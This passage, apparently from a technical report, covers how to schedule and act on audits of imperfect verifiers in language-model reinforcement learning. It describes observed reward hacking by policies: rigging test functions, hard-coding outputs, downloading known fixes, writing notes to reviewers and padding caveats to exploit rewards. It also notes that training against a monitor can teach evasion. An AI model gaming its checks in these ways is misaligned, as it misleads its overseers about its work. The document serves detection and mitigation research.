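If the developer wants a 98% chance of finding the error before it reaches half, one audit has to fall between steps 20 and 76. Nobody knows in advance when the error will appear, so audits can be at most 56 steps apart. Training usually continues while people label the answers, which shortens the interval further. If labelling takes as long as 15 steps, the limit is 41 steps. In general,

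longest interval = D · log₂( [L / (1 − L)] / [s / (1 − s)] ) − labelling time

where D is the number of steps in which the odds double, L is the largest share the developer will tolerate, and s is now the smallest share that the audit finds reliably. For a 98% chance, s is about 4/n.

Half of all accepted answers is a generous limit. The table compares it with a limit of 10%, ignoring labelling time:

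| Labels per audit | Longest interval (limit 50%) | Labels per 100 steps | Longest interval (limit 10%) | Labels per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 steps | 140 | 3.5 steps | 1,400 |
| 100 | 46 steps | 220 | 14 steps | 710 |
| 200 | 56 steps | 360 | 24 steps | 820 |
| 400 | 66 steps | 600 | 35 steps | 1,160 |

Doubling the size of the audit adds only about 10 steps to the interval, because it gives the error only one more doubling before it reaches the limit. Small, frequent audits therefore need fewer labels to find new errors, as long as each audit is large enough to find an error well below the limit.

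These intervals assume that the auditor can recognize a new type of error from a single example. In the invented run, 18% of accepted answers were wrong from the start, so one more wrong answer in 200 would not stand out in a count. An auditor who only counted wrong answers would need a rise of about 11 percentage points to detect the change reliably. By then, the new error would make up about 13% of accepted answers, and the longest interval for a limit of 50% would shrink from 56 steps to about 27. Reading the wrong answers and sorting them by type therefore lets the auditor wait about twice as long between audits.

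The interval is also proportional to D, but nobody knows D for a loophole that hasn't appeared yet. In the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues, near misses took over within about 50 steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a judge that gave a bonus for one chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In most runs where the policy exploited the bonus, its use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after exploitation began. The exception was a feature with a rigid format, which took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, a doubling time of about 180 steps. A cautious developer would estimate D from the fastest growth seen in similar runs.

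### Fixed intervals

A fixed schedule is easy to plan, and nothing the policy does can postpone an audit. But it wastes labels while the policy is barely changing, and it can miss an error that spreads between audits. Scheduling audits by training step follows training more closely than scheduling them by day, although labeller availability may force a calendar schedule.

Early audits that find no problems don't justify stopping, because exploitation can start late. Wang and colleagues ran eight combinations of dataset and bonus, and the policy exploited the bonus in six, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A falling error rate isn't a safe reason to stop either. In research that Gupta and Joshi survey, some policies that could modify their verifier tried to, failed, stopped trying for a while, and later succeeded.

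Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used an early calendar schedule in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies, and the researchers added these comparisons to the old data, then used the combined data to train new reward models and then new policies. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, they collected comparisons on several policy snapshots at once.

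The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between answers from the early models and 67% of those from the newest policies, even though its training data included both kinds. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. They also trained two policies on equal amounts of data, and crowdworkers preferred the one whose data included answers from newer policies. The researchers collected comparisons each week for retraining, but they could also have used them to audit the previous reward model before training on them.

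Gupta and Joshi propose measuring error rates once at the start of training and once at the end, which is the sparsest fixed schedule. Researchers could report J and its uncertainty instead of the two separate rates. The protocol also calls for a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and for results from both the best and the final checkpoint. This would make published studies much easier to compare, but two audits can't guide a run in progress. They would also have missed the temporary fall in reward accuracy that He and colleagues saw around step 200 of their number-puzzle run.

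### Intervals set by distance

A developer can instead wait until the policy has moved a set distance from the last audited checkpoint. This saves labels when learning is slow and makes audits more frequent when it is fast. For example, the developer could audit again when the old labels' effective sample size falls below a minimum.

That rule is probably too strict to use for whole answers. Suppose the last audit has 1,000 labels and the developer wants an effective sample size of at least 200. If the log-weights are normally distributed, the rule requires a new audit once the KL divergence reaches 0.8 nats. For a 500-token answer, this is only 0.0016 nats per token, which a policy could exceed after very few updates. Calculating the effective sample size over types of answer would give a more practical rule, as long as the types include the new error.

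KL divergence can also roughly measure training progress. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy during much of training. If a run follows that pattern, audits at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats are evenly spaced in reward. Auditing at every nat would require more and more audits for the same gain in reward.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) gives a different reason to measure distance. It uses answers sampled before training to predict how a policy will respond to a change in its reward model. When the change reduced the reward for something the policy already did often, the policy moved further from its starting point, and a 30-step trial run ranked such changes wrongly. The paper recommends tracking the KL divergence and repeating the measurement at a later checkpoint.

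The main weakness of a distance rule is that a rare loophole hardly affects the distance. If a loophole grows from 0.5% to 4% of answers and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 0.05 nats, so the rule would not trigger an audit. It would trigger one if the share of answers that start with a heading rose from 10% to 90%, even if headings make no difference to the verifier, because the divergence would be about 1.8 nats.

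### Alarms

Alarms use signals that take little compute to calculate at every step. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking the distribution of scores, the rejection rate, disagreement among verifiers, and answers that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. Moya and colleagues prove that the training log would look the same whether or not the accepted answers were wrong, so an alarm based on the log can prompt an audit but can't replace one.

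#### Acceptance rises but held-out accuracy doesn't

This signal compares the acceptance rate in training with accuracy on separate problems with trusted answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

The comparison can raise a false alarm when the policy sees the same prompts many times, because it may learn correct answers to them without improving on new ones. Running the training verifier on the held-out problems avoids this, because if its acceptance rate also rises there while accuracy does not, memorized answers can't explain the difference.

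Small test sets also cause false alarms. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 7.6 percentage points with 36 problems and 2.0 points with 500. Verma reports that the ranking of results from a 36-sample evaluation changed when the sample grew to 500.

The signal misses errors that spread while the policy is improving. In the arithmetic runs with a 10% tolerance, the policies became much more accurate over training even though the verifier came to accept almost everything, so an alarm triggered when accuracy levelled off would have come late.

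#### A second verifier disagrees

Bai and colleagues tested this idea by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies with one and scored them with the other. The two models' scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the gap between the weak judge and the panel of stronger models was a similar warning sign.

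The second verifier can be much less accurate than a gold label and still be useful, because it can check many more answers. Suppose it rejects 80% of the wrong answers that the first verifier accepted and 5% of the correct ones. If wrong answers grow from 0.5% to 2% of accepted answers, its rejection rate rises from 5.4% to 6.5%, which is about two standard errors with 2,000 answers. But a harmless change of style that makes it reject 7% of correct answers would raise the rate even more, without any increase in wrong answers. Labelling some of the answers on which the verifiers disagree would show whether errors or style caused the rise.

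This alarm does not go off when both verifiers accept the same errors. Two reward models trained on halves of one dataset are likely to accept many of the same errors. Language models from different developers are also likely to have many in common, though perhaps fewer.

#### Length or format changes suddenly

A jump in answer length, a new heading or a repeated phrase can be the first visible sign of an exploit, but ordinary learning also changes how a policy writes. In the run by Agnihotri and Kapoor, answers grew longer over 100 steps while the gap between the judge's rewards and the true accuracy hardly changed, so an alarm based on length would have been false. Monitoring for visible changes can just as easily miss an exploit, since adding "Certainly" barely changes the length of an answer, and a near miss in arithmetic looks exactly like a correct answer.

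Wang and colleagues tested more flexible detectors on the six runs where the policy had exploited the judge. The detectors had access to the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics but not the hidden bonus. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs, and access to the scores did not help. An agent that compared early and late checkpoints, proposed a shortcut and counted how often it appeared found all six. When it used the best language model, its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average.

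General-purpose coding agents also found all six, but some raised the alarm far too early. One did so at step 158 in a run where exploitation began at step 460, and another alarm came at step 121 in a run where it began at step 301. Wang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to surface features. Every run in this comparison contained an exploit, so the results don't show how often the detectors would raise a false alarm in a run without one.

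Given these gaps, an alarm should bring the next audit forward, but a lack of alarms shouldn't delay it beyond the longest interval the developer considers safe.

### Looking repeatedly without inflating false alarms

Frequent audits make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for one audit, but in a run with 20 independent audits and no drift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it.

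In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a standard test at the 5% level on streams of judge scores, repeating it after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of drift-free streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

#### CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to work by Page in 1954 and says it is meant to control false alarms while detecting changes quickly.

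Suppose 5% of accepted answers are normally wrong, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 15%. Each wrong answer adds log(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 to the score, and each correct answer adds log(0.85/0.95) = −0.11. If the score would fall below zero, it resets to zero. The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

While the share stays at 5%, a threshold of h gives an average of at least e^h labels before a false alarm, so a threshold of 6.9 gives at least 1,000. If the share rises to 15%, the alarm takes roughly 100 labels, and if it rises to 30%, about 27. The score carries over between audits, so the labels can come from many small ones.

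#### Anytime-valid tests

CUSUM limits the average rate of false alarms, but over a long enough run one will still happen. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the developer checks the results or when they stop. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses such tests to decide whether an updated model has become better or worse, because a labelling budget fixed in advance can waste labels or run out before the answer is clear.

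One way to build the test is as a series of bets against the claim that the share of wrong answers is at most p₀. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each label multiplies it by

1 + λ(x − p₀)

where x is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and the bettor chooses λ, which can't be negative, before seeing the label. If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so no betting strategy makes the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole run.

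With p₀ = 5% and λ = 2.1, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by about 3 and a correct one by about 0.89. If 2 of the first 40 accepted answers are wrong, the wealth is about 0.13. If 7 of the first 45 are wrong, the wealth is about 32, which triggers the alarm.

With a fixed bet, wealth shrinks during a long healthy period. After 400 labels at the normal 5% error rate, the wealth would typically be around two billionths. If the error rate then rose to 15%, it would take nearly 300 more labels for the wealth to return to 1. CUSUM's reset avoids this. A developer who prefers the stronger guarantee of betting can restart the bet after each clean audit with a higher threshold. With 10 restarts and a threshold of 200 each time, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

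Li's test adjusts its bets to past data, so it bets little while nothing seems to be changing. It raised false alarms in 3% of drift-free streams. On one dataset it detected a real change of judge version in 97% of streams, compared with 8% for a method related to CUSUM that Li calibrated to a similar false-alarm limit. On the other dataset the figures were 83% and 40%.

Li tested a changed judge on a fixed set of human-labelled answers, so the test was for changes in the verifier itself. To detect drift caused by the policy, a developer would run the same kind of test on gold labels for new rollouts. The rollouts should come from different prompts, because errors in answers to the same prompt tend to occur together, which may invalidate the test's guarantee.

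### Forecasting when exploitation will begin

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the timing before a run starts. They collected 325 coding runs, totaling more than 19.3 million rollouts, from 33 training recipes. Each recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt, and settings such as the learning rate.

The problems came from the programming site LeetCode and had one of two loopholes. In one, the policy could write its own run_tests function, which the grader would execute. In the other, it could pass by hard-coding the outputs of the examples in the prompt. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole.

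The starting policy's rate of loophole use predicted onset poorly. Some policies with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach onset, and the same starting policy reached onset at very different times under different recipes. Even repeated runs of one recipe varied, so the forecast is a range of onset times.

#### How the simulator works

SimHack assigns each prompt the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, exploits the loophole, or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities and calculates their advantages much as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for all the prompts, because rewarding an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. It estimates the size of these effects from real reference runs.

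Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, all with one recipe. They then predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, simulating each 100 times and comparing the results with real runs:

| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

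The average slightly understates both methods' errors. For one recipe with a low learning rate, both had an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the paper records such runs as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The 10 reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. Apart from sampling answers from the starting policy, the forecasts therefore took less compute than three full runs of the larger model. The same simulator can also compare many recipes.

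#### Rollout count and prompt order

Generating more rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce. Starting with the easiest prompts also led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

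They used the simulator to choose four other prompt orders and tested them in real runs. With these orders, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. An audit schedule copied from an earlier run could therefore be badly wrong if the rollout count or prompt order has changed.

The simulator also estimates which prompts are most likely to spread exploitation to others. For the second loophole, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. An auditor who concentrated on the most common accepted error would have watched the ordinary wrong programs instead of the hard-coding.

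#### Placing audits with a forecast

Onset is far too late for the first audit. If onset is forecast for step 200 and the odds of the exploit double every 10 steps, the exploit's share would be about 2% at step 144. Allowing for a forecast error of 11.3%, or about 23 steps, the developer should audit by about step 120 and regularly after that. The early end of the simulated range is a better guide than the median, because a fixed audit schedule works less well when exploitation starts early. SimHack was less dependable at that end, however. Its predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs would reach onset were better than predictions from five real runs for four recipes and worse for three.

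The forecast covers only loopholes that the developer knows about and can detect automatically, in runs that use the same pool of prompts. The paper's definition of an exploit also includes failed attempts and some correct programs with a rigged test function, so the exploit rate is not the share of accepted errors. A forecast can justify extra audits near the predicted time, but it doesn't justify skipping audits for unknown errors.

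*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) weakened an exact verifier in seven ways and trained policies against each version. An audit of the verifier alone and a short pilot run to measure how often the reward reached its maximum together predicted what kind of failure would follow, but not when. Such a prediction could help auditors decide what to look for.

### Audit rounds in large training runs

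Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger auditing effort in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments, which are tasks with their own tools and graders. They ran an audit round of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days.

Each round began with automatic checks of the logs for impossible results (such as two final grades in one session), sessions lost to technical failures, suspicious actions (such as reading the grader's files), and many sessions with exactly the same score. The team then reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting.

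Over the run, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Some of the problems directly affected the graders:

| Problem | Environments fixed | Example | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment revealed the reference answer | 60 | Feedback named every hidden test after a failed attempt | Report only correctness, scores and counts |
| A constant answer scored well | 16 | Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score | Adjust scores for guessing, for example with Youden's J |
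| The program delegated its work | 15 | A server supposedly written in Rust ran a Python server | Check the source code and build |
| The solution was available elsewhere | 14 | The project's version history contained the later fix | Remove later history and restrict network access |
| The program stored known outputs | 2 | A compiler with a table of outputs scored 1,247, against an honest best of 289 | Generate new test programs for each build |

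Fixing one problem often led the policy to another. After the team removed the later history from one set of programming tasks, 24 of 66 sessions in an audit downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. By the first audit after a fix, a new exploit may therefore be far more common than the 0.5% in the timing example, so that audit should come early. It should also include rejected answers, because some of the team's fixes blocked honest work.

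Scanning so many sessions can reveal very rare exploits. An exploit that occurs in 1 session in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in a round of 10,000 sessions. An audit of 200 answers has the same chance of including an error that occurs in 0.5% of answers. But the automatic checks detect mainly the patterns their designers thought of, and the best-scoring sessions are not a random sample. The rounds can reveal serious exploits, but they don't provide an estimate of precision or the false-positive rate, so a small random audit would still be useful.

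Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated reviews of all training environments before and during runs. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior. An audit schedule therefore also affects how much training a developer may have to discard, and it makes sense to keep a checkpoint from every clean audit.

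By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before returning to training. During the pause, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings.

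Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. More frequent automated reviews would therefore not have solved every problem. A second reviewer could check a random sample of dismissed flags to estimate how often reviewers dismiss correct ones.

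## Using audit results to correct training

A developer who finds that a verifier's error rates have risen can repair the verifier, return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain the reward model, or add gold labels to the reward. Each of these changes the verifier or the answers the policy writes next, so the audited error rates don't apply to training after the correction.

### Repairing the verifier or going back

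In the invented run, the loophole spreads to 40% of wrong answers. If the developer then makes the verifier reject every answer that uses it, the acceptance rate drops from 75.5% to 63.5%, the false-positive rate drops from 42% to 1.8%, and precision rises from 83% to 99%, even though the policy hasn't changed yet. A continuous plot of these figures will show a sudden fall in reward that is unrelated to what the policy learned.

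Rerunning the repaired verifier on stored answers gives new error figures, but they are probably too optimistic. The policy generated those answers while the old verifier was rewarding the loophole, so they contain many examples of the exploit the developer has just closed and few of any exploit the policy learns next. A reliable baseline needs newly labeled answers from checkpoints trained with the repaired verifier. Alarms also need new settings, because a cumulative-sum test that treats 17% wrong answers as normal would not trigger if the share rose from 1% to 10% after the repair.

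If the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint without changing the verifier, the audit of that checkpoint applies again. But training the same policy against the same verifier may well produce the same exploit again, so it makes sense to repair the verifier. The labelled answers from the abandoned part of the run are useful for testing the repair. Even a checkpoint with a clean audit may already use the exploit in a share of answers too small for the audit to detect.

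### Retraining a model that acts as verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining a verifier as the policy improved. The policy writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and the verifier is a language model that lists a proof's problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored the first training proofs. In each iteration, the team trained the verifier and then trained the policy against it. The improved policy wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single reading, and the team used these proofs to train the next verifier.

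At first, people labelled the new proofs with help from the verifier's analyses. The team later automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and further model calls check whether the problems it reports are real. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm none of the reported problems, it gets a 1. The team sends the remaining proofs to an expert or discards them. In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

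Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure. Their experiments also don't track the verifier's error rates across iterations, so the paper describes the retraining but doesn't show how well it kept up with the policy. Running the verifier repeatedly on the same proof helps with flaws that it sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw in 5% of runs, at least one of 64 runs will detect it 96% of the time. If it never detects the flaw, the proof gets full marks and enters the training data as correct. Dropping disputed proofs also leaves an easier set, so error rates measured on that set would probably be too low.

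The strongest outside evidence comes from mathematicians who graded the final system's best proofs and credited it with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence, because the team used its own verifier for grading and the policy had been trained to score well with it.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes reward models that favored long answers. More varied training data, adversarial examples and design changes often failed to keep this bias from affecting training. The developers therefore monitored answer length during the run and recalibrated the reward model as soon as the policy began to exploit the bias.

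Retraining may bring diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations with a gold-standard reward model in which each round of retraining reduced exploitation, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the base model each time was the most robust option but left the policy less room to improve.

A score of 0.7 may mean something different after the reward model is retrained, so the developer has to choose the acceptance threshold again before comparing error rates. The developer also can't fairly test the new model on the labels used to train it.

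### Spending gold labels where errors gain most

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues use gold labels directly in the reward and ask which answers to label when the budget is limited. They run a weak verifier on every answer and a strong one on some of the answers the weak one accepts.

One of their two environments uses LeetCode problems and has the run_tests loophole described earlier. Its strong verifier is the problem's real test suite. In the other, Countdown-Code, the policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes a solution file and a test, and its usual exploit is to replace the target in the solution file with the value of its expression. The strong verifier checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

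The experiments started with models that were already exploiting their verifiers. At that point, accepted errors made up 24.2% of rollouts in LeetCode, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 25.4% in Countdown-Code, with a 3-billion-parameter one. Each run then continued for 40 steps of 256 rollouts. The audits covered a third of accepted answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code.

The method sorts the groups in each batch by how many answers the cheap verifier accepted. It then checks every accepted answer in the groups with the fewest, moving up the list until the budget runs out. The reason lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. If the verifier accepts k of a group's K answers and the rest all get the same lower reward, each accepted answer has an advantage of

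√[ (K − 1)(K − k) / (K·k) ]

When advantages are calculated with the sample standard deviation, a wrong answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one the verifier accepts. The advantage falls to 1.68 if the verifier accepts four answers and to 0.56 if it accepts twelve. Checking a whole group takes k labels however many answers were accepted, so each label used on a group with few accepted answers cancels or reverses a stronger push towards the error.

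Such groups also contained more errors per accepted answer. In the first five steps on LeetCode, 55–63% of the targeted labels revealed an error, compared with 44–46% of labels in randomly chosen groups. Li and colleagues prove that, among ways to choose whole groups by acceptance count, their order leaves the least total advantage on accepted errors in a single update. The proof assumes a fixed penalty and that the value of a label does not rise with the acceptance count. The order may not give the best result after training.

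#### Why a caught error needs a penalty

Suppose a group has four accepted errors and twelve rejected answers. Before the audit, each accepted error has an advantage of +1.68 and each rejected answer −0.56. If the audit catches all four errors and gives them the same reward as the rejected answers, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Training on this group then neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit, but accepted errors in unaudited groups are still reinforced.

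To reverse the push, Li and colleagues give a caught error the reward

2b − a

where a is the reward for acceptance and b the reward for an ordinary failure. In LeetCode, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so a caught error gets −2.5. The advantages in the example become −1.68 for the caught errors and +0.56 for the others.

In LeetCode, the penalty reduced accepted errors far more than the ordinary failure reward did. At each step, the researchers checked the eight groups with the fewest accepted answers. Accepted errors still made up 46% of rollouts in the last ten steps when caught errors received the failure reward, compared with 0.04% when they received the penalty. Each figure comes from one run. Without the penalty, the exploit spread into groups where nearly every answer was accepted, and the groups with the fewest accepted answers then held no more errors than random ones. Even checking every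 accepted answer left 1–21% accepted errors across three runs with the failure reward, but none with the penalty.

#### Targeted and random audits compared

The main LeetCode comparison used the same penalty and budget rule for every method. The table covers the last ten steps. The first column of figures comes from the paper, and the other two are calculated from it and the reported share of correct answers.

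| Answers checked | Accepted errors, share of rollouts | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% | 41% | 85% |
| Random single answers (three runs) | 46–56% | 34–47% | 76–81% |
| Random whole groups (three runs) | 36–52% | 42–54% | 64–85% |
| Groups with fewest accepted answers (three runs) | 0–0.2% | over 99% | below 0.3% |

The targeted audits brought accepted errors near zero within about ten steps. They also used about half as many labels as either random method, because the label budget is a share of accepted answers and the policy soon produced fewer accepted answers. In Countdown-Code, a single run with random groups ended at 50% accepted errors, compared with 0.08% for the targeted run.

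Accepted errors understate how often the policy used the exploit. After training with random group audits, it defined its own tests in nearly every answer to new LeetCode problems. On the easiest third, 98.6% of answers did so, but only 1.9% were accepted errors because the program was usually correct anyway. An auditor who looked only at gold labels on these problems would have found almost nothing wrong. On the hardest third, 94.0% of answers defined their own tests and 31.8% were accepted errors.

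#### Small budgets, short runs and noisy corrections

The targeted method failed with an audit budget of 10% of accepted answers. Accepted errors still made up 40% and 45% of rollouts at the end of two LeetCode runs. With a 20% budget, they fell below 0.3% in both. At the lower budget, too few groups received a correction to outweigh the reinforcement in the others. Multiplying the corrections by about three solved this in one run.

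A much heavier penalty at the 10% budget worked only for a while. Accepted errors fell to 2% around steps 16–20, which would have looked like success if the run had ended there, but rose to 10% by step 40 and reached 45% within ten more steps when the researchers continued the run. All the main results come from 40-step runs, so they don't show whether the exploit would also return under the settings that worked. The researchers also didn't test audits that begin before an exploit is common.

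Random audits can keep accepted errors low if the correction also accounts for the errors they miss. In Countdown-Code, with 28% of accepted answers checked, each caught error got a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8, which made the average reward for an error the same as in a full audit. This brought accepted errors below 1% in all three runs, but the policies solved 6–12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted audits. A full audit came within about two points of the targeted method, so the gap did not come from aiming for the full audit's average update. Li and colleagues attribute it to noise in the corrections and the way the audits were spread over groups.

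A developer can test an audit plan before using it. The researchers labelled all accepted answers to about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint and calculated the average push on accepted errors under each plan. The sign of this average correctly predicted whether training would suppress the exploit in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with preregistered predictions. The size of the average did not reliably rank the plans.

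### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the cheap verifier's reward as it is and add a separate correction to each update. They estimate g, the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, from all the rollouts, and h, the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, from the audited ones. Moving against h alone could also suppress correct answers, because both kinds depend on the same parameters. They therefore remove the part of h that lies along g:

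v = h − [ (g·h) / ‖g‖² ] · g

and move the parameters against v. To a first approximation, this leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability taken from accepted errors must then go to correct answers. They call the method projected audit correction.

They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last of the six pairs. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and wrong digits before it, so copying the hint earned a reward. The model began with 30.5% of its answers correct and trained for 20 rounds of 16 answers. Without audits, it ended with the 99.4% acceptance and 2.2% correctness mentioned earlier. Final correctness with audits, averaged over five runs, was:

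| Share of accepted answers audited | Unprojected correction | Projected correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took only 72 labels per run. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, but the projection gave no advantage by the end.

The result may not carry over to larger tasks. Li and colleagues tried the projected correction in Countdown-Code, where the original version made the policy collapse within one step. After they adapted it to their optimizer, accepted errors still rose to 65% of rollouts, compared with 15% without the projection. These are single runs of a modified method. Still, they plausibly explain that the training verifier's reward keeps reinforcing accepted errors at every step, while the projection stops the correction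 from directly opposing that reward. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues made each correction at least as large as the ordinary update, which may have been enough for such a simple exploit.

### Alternating with a perfect verifier

A simpler approach is to replace the imperfect verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier for one step in every ten mostly prevented runs from levelling off. The policy kept improving, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier throughout. In a run heading for collapse, the same schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing collapse required a perfect verifier every second step.

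In most cases, the imperfect verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%, because the policy learned to include the trigger and solve the problem properly in the same answer. The verifier then accepted every answer and gave no learning signal, so the policy learned only from the steps scored with gold labels. A policy can therefore keep improving while the false-positive rate is 100%, but only with continued access to gold labels. If the developer stopped using them, training would stall because the policy would still be including the trigger.

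Alternation uses many labels. At 256 rollouts per step, perfectly verifying one step in every ten takes an average of 26 labels per step, and verifying one in every two takes 128. The targeted LeetCode audits used about 34 per step with the same number of rollouts, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

### Separating labels for training from labels for measurement

Audits aimed at suspicious groups make the verifier's error rate look higher than it is. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, the targeted labels would have overstated the share of accepted answers that were wrong by about 10–17 percentage points. Weighting labels by the inverse of their selection probability can't correct this, because the targeted method gives most groups with many accepted answers no chance of selection.

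Adding a small random sample of the remaining answers corrects the bias of a targeted audit. Suppose a batch has 1,000 accepted answers, and the targeted audit labels the 300 in the groups with the fewest accepted answers. It finds 180 errors, or 60%. The auditor then labels 50 of the other 700 at random and finds 20 errors, or 40%. The estimate for the whole batch is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%, or 46%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Pooling the 350 labels without weighting would give 57%.

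The bias is harder to track when the selection rule is updated during training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train policies on majority votes and obtain gold answers for 20% of the prompts. They select these prompts with classifiers, trained on the labels collected so far, that predict where the gold answer would change the advantages most. This improved on majority voting alone and closed much of the gap to training with all the gold answers. But if the share of errors among the selected prompts rose, the classifiers might simply have become better at finding errors.

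Using audit labels in the reward creates a separate problem. If an auditor labels a random sample before the update, those labels still give a fair estimate of verifier error for the current policy, even if training uses them afterwards. Over time, however, the policy learns to satisfy the source of the labels. It can learn to exploit the strong verifier's mistakes just as it exploited the weaker one's, and further labels from the strong verifier would mark the resulting wrong answers as correct. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which introduced the LeetCode environment, similarly warns that training against a monitor could teach the policy to evade it.

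Li and colleagues, like Moya and colleagues, measured their results with gold labels that never entered training, which avoids the bias from selective audits. But the same strong check produced both these labels and the ones used for training. This is safe in the digit task, where the check compares all twelve digits with the right answer, but less safe with a test suite, since Zhang found many mistakes in the extra tests for the Python exercises. A developer should therefore reserve some labels from a source that never influences the reward, such as human readers, and collect some of them on prompts that the policy doesn't train on.

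Once gold labels enter the reward, the reward's error rate differs from the verifier's, and both are worth recording. If random audits catch a quarter of the accepted errors in the invented run, the verifier's false-positive rate is still 42%, but only 31% of wrong answers are rewarded. The policy is now learning from a reward with the 31% rate, which would return to 42% if the audits stopped.
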